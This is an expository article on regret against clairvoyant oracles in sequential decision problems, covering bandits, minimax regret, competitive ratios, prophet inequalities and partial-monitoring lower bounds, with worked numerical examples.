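# Regret against a clairvoyant oracle in sequential decisions, and when it can be sublinear

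## What regret against a clairvoyant measures

In statistics, economics and machine learning, regret is the difference between the reward a decision-maker collects over a series of choices and the reward a better-informed decision-maker would have collected over the same series. The better-informed decision-maker is hypothetical and is usually called an "oracle" or "clairvoyant". For example, a doctor who gives each patient one of two untried treatments and a shop that sets prices without knowing its customers both have to act before they know enough. Regret measures the reward they lose because of this missing knowledge.

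### The decision problem

A sequential decision problem runs for T rounds, where T is the horizon. In each round the decision-maker takes an action, receives a reward and makes an observation, which may be the reward alone or may include the rewards other actions would have given. A policy is the rule that picks each action. It can use all earlier actions and observations, and its own coin flips, but no information from the future. *Regret in the On-Line Decision Problem* (1999), a survey, describes the hardest version, in which the reward depends on the action and the state of the world, and the decision-maker must act without knowing the state or even its probabilities.

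Robbins (1952), in *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*, gave an example that still serves. A player has two coins, A and B, and wins a dollar for every head in T tosses. Coin A lands heads with probability α and coin B with probability β, and the player knows neither number. Someone who knew both would toss the better coin every time and expect T × max(α, β) dollars. The player's regret is the expected shortfall from that sum. In general,

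R(T) = E[oracle's total reward] − E[policy's total reward],

with the two terms swapped when the totals are costs. The oracle in the coin problem knows the probabilities but not how the next toss will land; other oracles know the whole future, or only which single action would have paid best over the run, and one policy can have a different regret against each of them.

Robbins compared several ways to play. The crudest is to pick a coin at random and keep it, come what may. This gives up half the gap between the coins on every toss, which amounts to 50 cents when one coin always lands heads and the other never does. A more sensible rule keeps the coin after a head and switches after a tail. Robbins worked out its long-run loss per toss as

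δ × (1 − δ/(1 − γ)),

where γ is the average of α and β and δ is half the distance between them. The worst case pairs a coin that never lands heads with one that does so about 58.6% of the time, and there the player loses 17.2 cents a toss. That is much better than 50 cents, but it never shrinks. Over 10,000 tosses it adds up to about $1,716 and over a million to about $171,600, because the rule takes only the latest toss into account and abandons the better coin after every tail, however good that coin's record.

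Robbins then gave a rule that uses the whole record. Before play starts, the player draws up two sparse lists of rounds, such as 1, 4, 9, 16, ... for coin A and 2, 5, 10, 17, ... for coin B. The player tosses the assigned coin in each listed round and the coin with the better average so far in every other round. The listed rounds ensure that both averages keep getting more accurate, but they make up only 199 of the first 10,000 tosses and a shrinking share after that. The averages converge to α and β by the law of large numbers, so the player eventually tosses the better coin in nearly all the unlisted rounds, and the loss per toss tends to zero whatever α and β are.

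### One policy, many environments

A policy's regret depends on the environment, which the player does not know. In the coin problem, the environment is the pair (α, β). Regret can be reduced to a single number in several ways. Expected regret, which is what "regret" means here unless otherwise stated, averages over the random outcomes in one given environment. Worst-case regret is the largest expected regret over a stated set of environments. Bayesian regret is the average expected regret over that set, weighted by a prior, which is a probability distribution over the environments. Minimax regret is the smallest worst-case regret that any policy can guarantee, so it is a property of the problem rather than of any one policy.

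The set of environments can be very large. In *Multiarmed Bandits in the Worst Case*, Cesa-Bianchi assumes nothing about how the rewards are generated and proves bounds that hold for any assignment of rewards to actions.

*The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972) contains a puzzle that shows how these quantities are related and is small enough to solve completely. Three numbered coins are hidden from the player. Either two are pennies and one is a dime, or the reverse, and the player has to guess the denomination of the odd coin. A wrong guess costs 8. The player may first pay 1 to look at one coin. The player also pays a tax of 10 if the odd coin is a penny, or receives a bonus of 20 if it is a dime, regardless of the player's decisions. An oracle that knew the coins would pay the same tax or receive the same bonus, so neither affects the regret.

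A player who does not look can do no better than guess by flipping a fair coin, for a regret of 4. Suppose instead that the player looks at a coin chosen at random and guesses the opposite denomination. The guess fails only if the player has happened on the odd coin itself, which occurs one time in three, so the regret is 1 + 8/3 = 3⅔ in each of the six possible arrangements. The minimax regret therefore cannot exceed 3⅔. To show that it cannot be less either, Savage gave the six arrangements equal weight and worked out the average regret of every definite course of action:

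- guessing without looking: 4
- looking and then ignoring what one saw: 5
- looking and guessing the denomination one saw: 6⅓
- looking and guessing the opposite: 3⅔

Randomising among these cannot bring the average regret below 3⅔, and no policy's worst-case regret is lower than its average, so the minimax regret is exactly 3⅔.

Proofs about long runs also have two parts, an upper bound and a lower bound. The upper bound concerns one policy and must hold in every environment in the set. The lower bound must hold for every policy, but a single hard environment, or a mixture of hard environments, is enough to prove it. The Bayesian regret of the best policy under any prior is a lower bound on the minimax regret, so non-Bayesians also use priors in their proofs.

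In sequential problems the two bounds rarely match exactly, and researchers are usually satisfied if they agree up to a constant factor. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Blackwell's Approachability* (2015) gives a typical upper bound for exponential weights, a policy that favours actions with good records. The player sees the losses of all K actions after each round. For suitably scaled losses, the regret against the best fixed action over T rounds is at most √((T/2) × log K), or about 107 with ten actions and 10,000 rounds. This bound alone doesn't rule out another policy with a regret of only 10.

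### Growth rates and the sublinear line

Most results in this field give the rate at which regret grows with T. The table shows regret per decision for the common rates, using natural logarithms and setting every constant factor to one.

| Total regret | T = 100 | T = 10,000 | T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |
| log T | 0.046 | 0.00092 | 0.000014 |
| √T | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
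| T^(2/3) | 0.22 | 0.046 | 0.01 |
| T (linear) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Regret is sublinear if R(T)/T tends to zero as T grows. *Learning and Information in Stochastic Networks and Queues* (2021) treats this as a requirement for a good algorithm, and the table shows why. In every row but the last, the average loss per decision tends to zero, so the policy's average reward per round approaches the oracle's, although total regret may still grow without limit. In the last row, the policy keeps losing the same amount per round however long it runs, as Robbins's player does when switching coins after each tail.

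Sublinear rates differ in how long a policy takes to reach a given regret per decision. To bring the regret per decision down to 0.01, a policy with regret log T needs about 650 rounds, one with √T needs 10,000 and one with T^(2/3) needs a million. Constants can reverse this ranking over any realistic horizon. A regret of 50 log T is about 460 at T = 10,000, where √T is 100. At a million rounds, 50 log T is about 691 and √T is 1,000.

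Sublinear regret means that a player's average reward approaches the oracle's, which may itself be low. If both coins land heads one time in a hundred, a player with no regret still earns only a cent a toss. It also matters whether the loss per round vanishes in each environment separately or in all of them at once. Robbins proved that it vanishes for each fixed pair of coins. But the closer two coins' probabilities of heads are, the longer it takes to tell the coins apart, so the most damaging pair at 100 tosses need not be the most damaging at 10,000. Robbins also defined the minimax loss for n tosses but left its value as an open question.

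### Where the measure came from

Savage brought minimax regret into statistics, first in a paper, *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951), and then in the book with the coin puzzle, first published in 1954. He started from a rule of Abraham Wald, the founder of statistical decision theory, which is to choose the act whose worst possible loss is smallest. Savage objected with the example of a ladder that may be defective. Throwing it away and buying another means a loss of 1 either way. Using it means a loss of 10 if it is defective and a gain of 1 if it is sound. Anyone who follows Wald's rule must throw the ladder away, however many tests suggest that it is sound, because only a new ladder keeps the worst loss down to 1.

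Subtracting the best available result in each case gives discarding the ladder a regret of 0 if the ladder is defective and 2 if it is sound. Using it has a regret of 9 if it is defective and 0 if it is sound. Each act now has positive regret in one case, so a test that tells the two cases apart becomes worth having. Savage claimed little credit for this change, saying that in the problems Wald regarded as typical, the best attainable income is zero, so cost and regret are the same.

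Savage called the quantity "loss" in his book. He rejected "regret" as "charged with emotion" and apt to suggest that the person always finds out how large it was. His warning is still a good one, because a player who keeps coin A to the end never learns what coin B would have paid, yet has the same regret in the technical sense as a player who does learn it. An analyst calculates regret against an oracle by subtraction, whether or not anyone feels regret. The feeling is studied separately, for instance in a theory that the economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden published in 1982, in which people anticipate regret and make choices to avoid it.

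In an address given in November 1951 and published the next year, Robbins extended the comparison from a single choice to a long run and called it the loss "due to ignorance of the true state of affairs". According to Lai and Siegmund's memoir *Herbert Robbins* (2018), the rule with the two sparse lists became a prototype for a class of methods in control engineering.

James Hannan, one of Robbins's students, dropped the assumption that the coins have fixed biases. In his 1957 paper, a player repeatedly faces an opponent whose moves need not follow any probability law. An oracle that foresaw each move would be far too strong a benchmark here, so Hannan used a weaker one. *Approachability, Regret and Calibration* (2013) explains that the comparison is between the player's average payoff and what the player would have got by always repeating the same action.

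Hannan's strategy is to play, in each round, a smoothed version of the best reply to the opponent's past moves (Gilliland and Ramamoorthi, *A Conversation with James Hannan*, 2010). Without the smoothing, an opponent who knew the rule could predict every reply and exploit it. *Approximation to Bayes Risk in Sequences of Non-Finite Decision Problems*, a thesis Gilliland wrote under Hannan, shows that average regret is of order 1/√T, so total regret is of order √T, whatever the opponent does. Few people noticed the result until computer scientists rediscovered it in the 1990s. A strategy is now called "Hannan consistent" if its average regret has a limit no greater than zero.

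Blackwell (1956) reached the same result by geometry. *An analog of the minimax theorem for vector payoffs* studies whether a player in a repeated game with vector payoffs can force the average vector towards a chosen target set, whatever the opponent does. To apply this to regret, one takes the vector to be the player's payoff together with a record of the opponent's move. The target set is then every combination in which the average payoff is at least what the best fixed action would earn against the opponent's observed mix of moves. *Response-Based Approachability and its Application to Generalized No-Regret Algorithms* (2013) explains that Blackwell's theorem applies because the target set is convex and, for each mix of the opponent's moves, the player has a reply that gives a vector inside it.

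Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, returned to rewards with fixed but unknown distributions and used the word "regret", still in quotation marks. They wrote it as a sum over the inferior actions, where each term is the gap between the action's mean reward and the best mean, multiplied by the expected number of times the policy takes that action. A good policy must therefore try the inferior actions rarely. Robbins's 1952 lists fixed those trials in advance, although the ideal schedule depends on quantities the player does not know. Lai and Robbins instead used the data to schedule the trials, through upper confidence bounds on each action's mean. They obtained regret of order log T, which they proved to be the slowest growth possible for any policy that does well in every environment.

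### The order of work

A guarantee of sublinear regret must first specify what the oracle knows, because regret has no meaning until that is clear. The same policy can have sublinear regret against one oracle and linear regret against another. The next step, before searching for a better policy, is to find out whether any policy can have sublinear regret against the chosen oracle. There may be none if one early mistake can do permanent damage.

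Choosing the policy comes third because the choice depends on what the policy can observe, whether the environment changes and whether a forecast is available. The last step is to check the guarantee, including its constants, at the horizon that matters. For example, if no reward exceeds 1, a bound of 1,000 × √T is larger than the most the oracle could earn in total until T reaches one million.

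## Choosing what the oracle knows

### Four oracles and one coin game

Most regret bounds use one of four oracles. A model oracle knows the probabilities that govern the environment but sees each outcome no earlier than the policy does. An oracle with k steps of foresight knows the probabilities and also sees, before each action, the outcomes of the current round and the next k − 1 rounds. A path oracle sees every outcome of the run before the first round. A best-fixed-action oracle also sees the whole run in advance but must play the same action in every round.

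Merlis, Baudry and Perchet (2024), in *The Value of Reward Lookahead in Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate foresight with a driver. The driver has one step of foresight if they can see which roads are free at each intersection, several steps if they can see passengers waiting further along the route, and full foresight if they learn before setting off which destination will pay.

A simple game shows how much the choice of oracle matters. A player guesses each of 1,000 tosses of a fair coin and scores a point for every correct guess. Any policy scores 500 on average, because each guess has an even chance of being right. The model oracle also averages 500, since knowing that the coin is fair doesn't help it guess. The path oracle scores 1,000, as does an oracle with one step of foresight, which sees each toss before guessing. The best fixed guess is whichever side comes up more often, and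 it scores 500 plus the distance between the number of heads and 500. Over T fair tosses, the number of heads differs from T/2 by about √(T/(2π)) on average, which is about 12.6 for 1,000 tosses. The player's expected regret is therefore 0 against the model oracle, about 12.6 against the best fixed guess and 500 against the path oracle.

The table adds a coin that lands heads 60% of the time and a trick coin that alternates between heads and tails.

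| Expected score in 1,000 tosses | Fair coin | 60% heads | Alternating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model oracle | 500 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Best fixed guess | 512.6 | 600 | 500 |
| One step of foresight | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Path oracle | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Among oracles that know the model, each extra step of foresight raises the expected score or leaves it unchanged, because an oracle can ignore what it sees. This orders them from the model oracle, which sees no steps ahead, up to the path oracle, which sees all of them. The path oracle also does at least as well as the best fixed action, because it can repeat that action.

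Neither the best fixed action nor the model oracle is always the stronger benchmark. The best fixed guess is 12.6 points ahead with the fair coin and 500 behind with the alternating one. An oracle with limited foresight can also fall behind the best fixed guess. If the player has to call each toss one round ahead, seeing the current toss doesn't help with a fair coin, so an oracle with one step of foresight has an expected score of only 500, while the best fixed guess still averages about 512.6. Regret against the best fixed action can be negative in environments that vary, as *Online Convex Optimization Using Predictions* (2015) points out. For example, a player who notices the pattern in the alternating coin scores nearly 1,000, for a regret of about −500.

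With the fair coin, regret against the path oracle is T/2 under every policy, so it grows linearly. Regret against the best fixed guess grows like √T. At a million tosses it is about 399, or 0.0004 a toss. The game also gives a lower bound for players who face an arbitrary sequence. Every policy averages a regret of 12.6 over all sequences of 1,000 tosses, so every policy has a regret of at least 12.6 on some sequence. The upper bound for exponential weights is 18.6 with two actions and 1,000 rounds, so exponential weights is close to the best possible policy.

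Some benchmarks lie between the best fixed action and the path oracle. One lets the oracle change its action at most s times. *Competitive ratio versus regret minimization* (Daniely and Mansour, 2019) gives a policy whose regret against this oracle is of order √(s × T × log(TN)), where N is the number of actions. This is sublinear when s is much smaller than T. Another benchmark is the best policy from a list of N complete policies. In the coin game, adding "alternate" to the list raises the benchmark to about 1,000 for the trick coin, and a longer list raises the regret bound only through log N.

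### Separating luck from ignorance

Suppose that outcomes follow some probability law. Adding and subtracting the model oracle's expected reward splits regret against the path oracle in two:

E[path oracle] − E[policy] = (E[path oracle] − E[model oracle]) + (E[model oracle] − E[policy]).

The first bracket is the value of perfect information, which depends only on the environment, not on the policy. The second is the loss from not knowing the model, which a policy can reduce by learning. Neither can be negative, because the path oracle can take the same actions as the model oracle, and no policy without foresight has a higher expected reward than the model oracle. Their sum is therefore sublinear only if both are.

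For the coin with 60% heads, the path oracle scores 1,000 and the model oracle, which always says heads, expects 600, so the value of perfect information is 400. A player who doesn't know the bias might guess whichever side has come up more often so far and pick at random when the two are tied. This player says tails about 12.5 times on average, nearly always early on, and loses 0.2 points in expectation each time. Not knowing the model therefore loses the player about 2.5 points in total, however long the game lasts. Regret against the path oracle is the sum of the two parts, about 402.5 points, and no learning method can remove the 400 that come from the value of perfect information.

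It is useful to estimate the value of perfect information before working on a policy. If the rounds are independent and actions don't affect later rounds, this value is T times the value for one round, so it grows linearly in T unless the one-round value is zero. It can grow more slowly when the rounds share a resource. For a shop with 1,000 units to sell over a season, what matters is mainly total demand, in which random ups and downs largely cancel. Analysts of such problems often use a benchmark in which demand equals its average.

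The split also explains why minimising expected regret and maximising expected reward select the same policy when the distribution is known. The oracle's expected reward does not depend on the policy chosen. Yu, Shi and colleagues (2020) derive this in *The Power of Predictions in Online Control* for linear systems with quadratic costs, where the smallest achievable regret equals the best expected cost with the available forecasts minus the expected cost with full foresight.

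The equivalence fails for worst-case regret. Suppose a firm can launch a new product or keep its old one. In a boom the new product earns 100 and the old one 20; in a slump they earn 0 and 5. If the two cases are equally likely, the new product's expected reward is 37.5 higher (50 against 12.5) and its expected regret is 37.5 lower (2.5 against 40). But a firm that wants the best worst-case reward keeps the old product, which always earns at least 5, while one that wants the smallest worst-case regret launches the new product, whose regret is at most 5, compared with 80 for the old one. The choices differ because the oracle earns 100 in the boom and only 5 in the slump, so subtracting its reward changes the old product's worst case from the slump to the boom. Yu and colleagues find that in control, too, the policy with the lowest worst-case cost can differ from the one with the lowest worst-case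 regret.

### The value of perfect information as a covariance

Seeing the future is worth something only if it would change what one does. Aldridge (2026), in *Regret Equals Integrated Covariance*, turns this into an exact formula for problems with a single decision. The decision z has to minimise c·z + h(z), where h is known and c is a random vector of costs with mean μ. Someone who knows only the distribution of c can do no better than to act as if c were equal to μ, because the cost is linear in c. Let z*(c) be the best decision once c is known, and let c_s = μ + s(c − μ) be a scaled-down version of the uncertainty, with none at s = 0 and all of it at s = 1. Then

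value of perfect information = −∫₀¹ Cov(c_s, z*(c_s))/s ds.

The covariance measures how much costs and decisions move together. It is negative or zero here because the best decision uses less of whatever has become more expensive.

The proof follows the lowest achievable cost as c moves in a straight line from μ to its actual value. The best decision at each point gives the slope of this cost. Adding up the slopes along the line gives the cost with hindsight, whereas using the starting slope throughout gives the cost of acting on the mean. The average difference between these two costs is the value of perfect information. The decision's response never weakens along the line, so the integrand is largest at s = 1, where it equals the plain covariance −Cov(c, z*(c)). Plain covariance is therefore an upper bound on the value of perfect information and is generally too high.

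In Aldridge's example, z can be anything from 0 to 1, there is no h, and c is uniformly distributed between −2 and 1. We can treat z as the share of a job that a contractor takes on, and a negative cost as a profit. The mean cost is −½, so a contractor who knows only the distribution takes the whole job and expects a profit of ½. With hindsight, the contractor takes the job only when it is profitable, for an expected profit of ⅔. The value of perfect information is therefore ⅙. Plain covariance gives ⅓, which is twice the correct value. The integral gives the correct value because it accounts for small uncertainties not changing the contractor's decision. When the uncertainty is scaled by a factor s of ⅓ or less, the cost is never positive, so the contractor would take the whole job anyway and the integrand is zero.

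If the best decision is a linear function of the costs plus a constant, the value of perfect information is exactly half the plain covariance, whatever the distribution. This covers quadratic problems without inequality constraints, such as choosing a portfolio with a fixed budget and short sales allowed. *Regret Equals Covariance* (Aldridge, 2026) gives the full covariance for these problems, which is twice the correct value, because its cost comparison omits the quadratic term h.

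The identity shows which decisions make foresight valuable. It doesn't generally make the value of perfect information easier to compute, since estimating the covariance also means solving the problem again for each simulated outcome. It covers only single-stage problems, so it can't be applied directly to a policy that observes outcomes and adapts. If the contractor faces T independent jobs of this kind, though, the total is T/6, and regret against the path oracle is linear in T.

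### For and against the path oracle

The path oracle needs no probability model. Daniely and Mansour point out that an analysis based on random arrivals is sensitive to the arrival process and to assumptions such as independence, and that comparison with an omniscient algorithm avoids both problems. An analyst can also compute the oracle's reward from the records of a finished run if they show what the other actions would have earned. A sublinear regret bound against the path oracle also implies sublinear regret against every other oracle in the table. Yu and colleagues chose the path oracle because, in control, the best linear rule in hindsight can perform arbitrarily worse than the best unrestricted plan, so an algorithm that matches the linear rule may still perform badly.

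However, the path oracle penalises bad luck. With the 60% coin, a player who knows the bias and plays perfectly has a regret of 400, and one who guesses at random has a regret of 500. A reader who sees only the 400 might conclude that the first player plays badly. Daniely and Mansour report a related complaint that worst-case comparisons with omniscient algorithms are too pessimistic, and that for many tasks no algorithm does well by them.

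The objection is serious for a regret figure taken alone, but it matters little for ranking policies, because luck adds the same amount to every policy's expected regret in a given environment. Some methods also remove the effect of luck. Yu and colleagues propose a "performance ratio", which divides a policy's cost by that of the best policy with the same forecasts, so it measures only how well the policy uses the information it has. Another method keeps the path oracle but penalizes it for using information about the future.

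The model oracle is the natural choice if the probabilities are stable and only need to be learned. The best fixed action suits problems where no probability model is credible but one action could plausibly do well throughout. The path oracle is reasonable if the value of perfect information is small compared with T. Otherwise, regret against it mostly reflects randomness that no learner could have predicted.

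### Differences and ratios

Computer scientists often compare a policy with an oracle by a ratio rather than a difference. For rewards, a policy's competitive ratio is the largest fraction of the path oracle's reward that the policy is guaranteed to earn in expectation in every environment considered. For costs, it is the smallest multiple of the oracle's cost that the policy never exceeds, usually allowing for an additive constant, so it is at least 1.

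The best-known result about rewards is the prophet inequality. A player opens a series of boxes with independent random prizes and knows the distribution of each prize. After opening a box, the player must either take the prize and stop or give it up for good. The "prophet" is a path oracle and always takes the largest prize. If the prophet's expected prize is M, the player can always secure an expected prize of at least M/2 with a single threshold, by taking the first prize worth at least M/2. Let p be the probability that there is such a prize.

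- The player collects M/2 with probability p, and sometimes an excess above it.
- The player reaches any given box with probability at least 1 − p, and so expects an excess of at least 1 − p times the sum of the boxes' expected excesses over M/2.
- That sum is at least M − M/2 = M/2, because the largest prize can't exceed M/2 by more than all the excesses put together.

The total is at least p × M/2 + (1 − p) × M/2 = M/2.

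An example with two boxes shows that no policy can guarantee more than half of the prophet's expected reward. The first box contains 1 dollar for certain. The second contains 100 dollars with probability 1% and is otherwise empty. The player expects 1 dollar from either box. The prophet takes the 100 dollars when they are there and the 1 dollar otherwise, and so expects 1.99 dollars. As the second prize becomes larger and rarer with the same mean, the ratio of the player's expected reward to the prophet's approaches one half. Since the player knows both distributions, the whole gap is the value of perfect information.

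Merlis and colleagues show that such "long-shot" rewards are also the worst case when actions change the state. In the worst environments with S states, A actions and H rounds, a decision-maker without foresight earns about 1/(S × A × H) of what it would earn with full foresight, up to logarithmic factors.

Comparing the player and the prophet by difference instead of ratio changes which cases are hard. Suppose the boxes are rescaled so that the first contains a sure amount a, between 0 and 1, and the second contains 1 with probability a. The player expects a, the prophet expects 2a − a², and the difference is a(1 − a). The difference peaks at ¼ when a = ½ and vanishes as a approaches zero, which is the worst case for the ratio. According to *Additively Competitive Secretaries* (Mahdian, Mao and colleagues, 2026), Hill and Kertz proved in 1981 that ¼ is the best possible bound on the difference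 for any number of boxes with prizes between 0 and 1.

Mahdian and colleagues apply the same test to the secretary problem, in which a firm interviews candidates in random order and must accept or reject each on the spot. The firm knows only that the candidates' values lie between 0 and 1. The classical rule is to let the first 1/e of the candidates (about 37%) go by and then hire the first who is better than all of them. Its ratio of 1/e is the best possible, but its regret can reach 1 − 1/e, or about 0.632, when one candidate is worth 1 and all the others are worth almost nothing.

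A falling threshold does much better. Suppose interviews run from time 0 to time 1, and the firm hires the first candidate whose value is at least 1 minus the current time. If the best candidate is worth d more than the one the firm would otherwise hire, there is a window of length at least d in which the firm would hire the best candidate on arrival. The firm therefore misses this candidate with probability at most 1 − d, so its regret is at most d(1 − d), which again can't exceed ¼. If the firm also requires the candidate to be the best so far, a suitable threshold lowers the regret to 0.190. Mahdian and colleagues prove that no policy can guarantee less than 0.152. If the firm may hire k candidates, the best achievable regret is of order √k, and the loss per hire against a path oracle vanishes as k grows.

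A policy can earn a constant fraction of the oracle's reward and still have linear regret. If the oracle earns 1 a round, a policy that always earns half as much has a regret of T/2, as random guessing does in the coin game. Regret can also be linear when approximate regret, or γ-regret, is sublinear, because γ-regret compares the policy with only γ times the best possible reward. Researchers use γ-regret when finding the exact optimum would take too much computation, as in routing and clustering problems. Glasgow and Rakhlin (2023), in *Tight Bounds for γ-Regret via the Decision-Estimation Coefficient*, note that a γ-regret of Δ × T is similar to an ordinary regret of (1 − γ + Δ) × T. If γ = 0.9, a policy whose γ-regret per round goes to zero may still lose a tenth of the best possible reward indefinitely.

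Conversely, sublinear regret guarantees a ratio approaching 1 only if the oracle's total reward grows in proportion to T. If the oracle earns 50 in total and T = 10,000, a regret bound of √T is 100, which is more than the oracle's total reward.

The choice between a ratio and a difference depends partly on the units. A ratio stays the same if all rewards double, and *A Minimax-MDP Framework with Future-imposed Conditions for Learning-augmented Problems* (2025) argues that this can make it more meaningful when demand varies widely. Adding the same sum to everyone's reward leaves a difference unchanged, so the tax and bonus in Savage's coin puzzle do not affect the regret, though they would change any ratio. Mahdian and colleagues prefer differences for money, and add that regrets from several independent decisions can be summed.

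In some problems, a policy can only guarantee a fraction of the oracle's reward. In *improving bandits*, an action's reward grows the more often it is taken, so trying k actions in turn may leave none of them taken often enough to give a high reward. *Algorithm Design and Stronger Guarantees for the Improving Multi-Armed Bandits Problem* (2025) describes a randomised policy that stays within a factor of √k of the best reward in every case, which is optimal. A policy based on upper confidence bounds has only logarithmic regret on some easy instances but can fall short by a factor of order k on others. The paper therefore uses data from similar problems to decide when to switch from the confidence-bound policy to the randomised one.

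### Can one policy have both guarantees?

Andrew, Barman and colleagues proved in *A Tale of Two Metrics* (2015, first published in 2013) that no policy can guarantee both sublinear regret and a constant competitive ratio for problems where changing one's action has a cost, such as switching servers on and off in a data centre. Regret here compares the policy with the best fixed action, while the ratio compares it with a path oracle, which may change its action over time. The result holds even when costs are linear and the action is a single number.

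Their simplest construction can be pictured as a dial set anywhere from 0 to 1. For example, suppose position x costs 0.5 + 30x in odd rounds and 0.5 + 30(1 − x) in even rounds, and moving the dial its full length costs 1. Regret is usually calculated from the position chosen before the round's cost is revealed, and the competitive ratio from the position chosen afterwards. A player who always moves to the low-cost end after seeing the cost incurs only 1.5 per round when the ratio is calculated. But that end has the high cost in the next round, so the same player incurs 30.5 per round when regret is calculated, against 15.5 for a dial that never moves. A player who leaves the dial in the middle has almost no regret but incurs about ten times the cost of an oracle that moves. Steeper costs make this factor arbitrarily large, and no compromise or randomisation avoids the trade-off between regret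 and the ratio.

The conflict between the two guarantees comes partly from a mismatch in timing. If the player must act before seeing the cost under both conventions, a constant ratio is impossible regardless of regret, because the environment can always assign a high cost to the player's expected position. Replacing the ratio by a difference does not remove the conflict in either case, because one guarantee compares the player with a fixed oracle and the other with an oracle that moves.

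Andrew and colleagues also showed how to trade regret against the competitive ratio when the action is a single number. Their policy multiplies the cost of moving by θ in its calculations, so it moves less readily. Its ratio is 1 + θ, and its regret is of order T/θ or θ, whichever is larger. If θ grows slowly with T, regret is sublinear and the ratio can grow arbitrarily slowly.

Their third theorem extends the impossibility to players who see each cost before acting, with movement costs included in the regret. Later results make this theorem doubtful. In *Revisiting Smoothed Online Learning*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) combine two policies in this setting, one with a good ratio and one with low regret. The combined policy's total cost exceeds the first policy's by at most a constant and the second's by at most order √(T log T). The proof of the third theorem uses the costs x/2 and (1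 − x)/2 on the same dial. For these costs, the bounds of Zhang and colleagues give both sublinear regret and a total cost of at most four times the oracle's plus 2. The results probably conflict because the earlier proof divides the run into blocks and considers only policies whose regret is never negative in any block, which excludes policies that lose in some blocks and gain in others.

Daniely and Mansour had already obtained both guarantees for problems with finitely many states in which the player sees each request before responding. One of their examples is a computer's cache, which holds k of n memory pages and must fetch any other page on request. Their policy makes at most about 2 log k times as many fetches as an optimal schedule with full foresight. Over any I consecutive rounds, its regret against the best fixed cache is of order k × √(I × log(nT)).

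*Simultaneous Competitive and Regret Guarantees for TCP Acknowledgment* (2026) does the same for a computer deciding when to confirm the data packets it has received. Waiting causes delay, while confirming each packet separately causes traffic. For any small ε, the cost of the paper's policy is at most 2 + ε times the path oracle's cost. The policy's expected regret against the best of k given policies grows only with the square root of the path oracle's cost.

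## Checking whether the problem can be learned at all

### Two worlds that look the same

The simplest proof that no policy can have sublinear regret uses two environments that look the same to the player but have different best actions. Suppose a mail filter must label each of 1,000 messages as spam or genuine. The messages all look alike, and the filter gets no feedback on its labels. Each wrong label adds 1 to the loss. The two environments are a "spam world", where every message is spam, and a "genuine world", where every message is genuine.

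Let N be the expected number of messages that the filter labels as spam. N is the same in both worlds because the filter receives the same information in both. An oracle makes no mistakes, so the filter's regret is 1,000 − N in the spam world and N in the genuine world. These add up to 1,000 for any policy, so every policy has a regret of at least 500 in one of the two worlds.

The same proof works whenever no action is best in both worlds and the observations are identical in both, whatever the player does. If every action's shortfalls in the two worlds add up to at least Δ per round, the player's regret is at least Δ × T/2 in one of them. A player's own choices can also make the two worlds impossible to tell apart, for example always charging a price at which two demand curves predict the same sales, or taking an irreversible action that rules out further observations.

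Most environments can be told apart eventually, and then the argument gives a weaker bound. Suppose coin A lands heads half the time. Coin B lands heads with probability ½ + ε in the high world and ½ − ε in the low world, and each head pays 1. Let N_high and N_low be the expected number of times the player tosses B in each world. The two regrets add up to

ε(T − N_high) + ε × N_low = ε × T − ε(N_high − N_low).

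To keep this small, the player must toss B much more often in the high world than in the low one, which requires evidence about which world it is. Pinsker's inequality limits the difference N_high − N_low to T × √(D/2), where D is the relative entropy between the records of play in the two worlds, a measure of how well the records distinguish them. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Minimax Regret in Partial Monitoring* (Lattimore and Szepesvári, 2019) uses this inequality throughout. Each toss of B adds about 8ε² to D, so over T rounds N_high − N_low is at most about 2ε√T × T. Setting ε = 1/(4√T) makes this bound T/2. The two regrets then add up to at least √T/8, so one of them is at least √T/16.

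With 10,000 rounds, coin B lands heads 50.25% or 49.75% of the time, and every policy has a regret of at least about 6.2 in one of the two worlds. If ε were much larger, the player would soon find out which world it was, and if ε were much smaller, each mistake would add almost no regret. The bound holds even if the player sees how B lands in every round, so it doesn't come from limited feedback. It is also consistent with the logarithmic regret of Lai and Robbins, because they kept the coins fixed as T grew, whereas here the coins become more alike.

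The method can also be used to prove limits on how reliable a policy can be. With two actions and normally distributed rewards, for any policy there is an environment in which regret reaches the order of √(T × log(1/δ)) with probability at least δ. *Minimax Quantile Lower Bounds for Interactive Statistical Decision Making with Privacy* (2026) extends this known result to more general problems.

Proving the best possible lower bound sometimes requires a prior over more than two worlds. Lattimore and Szepesvári prove that in any game with finitely many actions, the minimax regret equals the highest Bayesian regret that priors over finitely many worlds can force on every policy. The technique Savage used for his coin puzzle can therefore give the best possible lower bound in these games.

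### Four classes of games

Partial monitoring is the study of games in which players may not see their own losses. The player knows two tables, which give the loss and the signal for every combination of action and outcome. An opponent secretly fixes the sequence of outcomes before play begins. In each round the player acts and sees only the signal. Regret is measured against the best fixed action. Lattimore and Szepesvári (2018), in *Cleaning up the neighborhood*, completed the proof that every game with finitely many actions, outcomes and signals belongs to one of four classes. The minimax regret is linear in "hopeless" games, of order T^(2/3) in "hard" games, of order √T in "easy" games (up to logarithmic factors) and zero in "trivial" games.

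The mail filter without feedback is hopeless:

| Hopeless | Message is spam | Message is genuine |
|---|---|---|
| Label as spam | loss 0, no signal | loss 1, no signal |
| Label as genuine | loss 1, no signal | loss 0, no signal |

The game becomes hard, but not hopeless, if the filter can ask the recipient at a cost of 1:

| Hard | Message is spam | Message is genuine |
|---|---|---|
| Label as spam | loss 0, no signal | loss 1, no signal |
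| Label as genuine | loss 1, no signal | loss 0, no signal |
| Ask the recipient | loss 1, signal "spam" | loss 1, signal "genuine" |

Asking about a message always gives an average loss at least ½ higher than using the better label. If the filter asks about m messages, it learns the share of spam to within about 1/√m, and this error can add about 1/√m to its regret on each remaining message. The total, m/2 + T/√m, is smallest when m = T^(2/3). For a million messages, this gives 10,000 questions and a regret of about 15,000. No policy can improve on the T^(2/3) rate, because when the share of spam differs from one half by about T^(−1/3), it takes about T^(2/3) questions to learn whether it is above or below, and a filter that doesn't learn this incurs about T^(2/3) regret from wrong labels.

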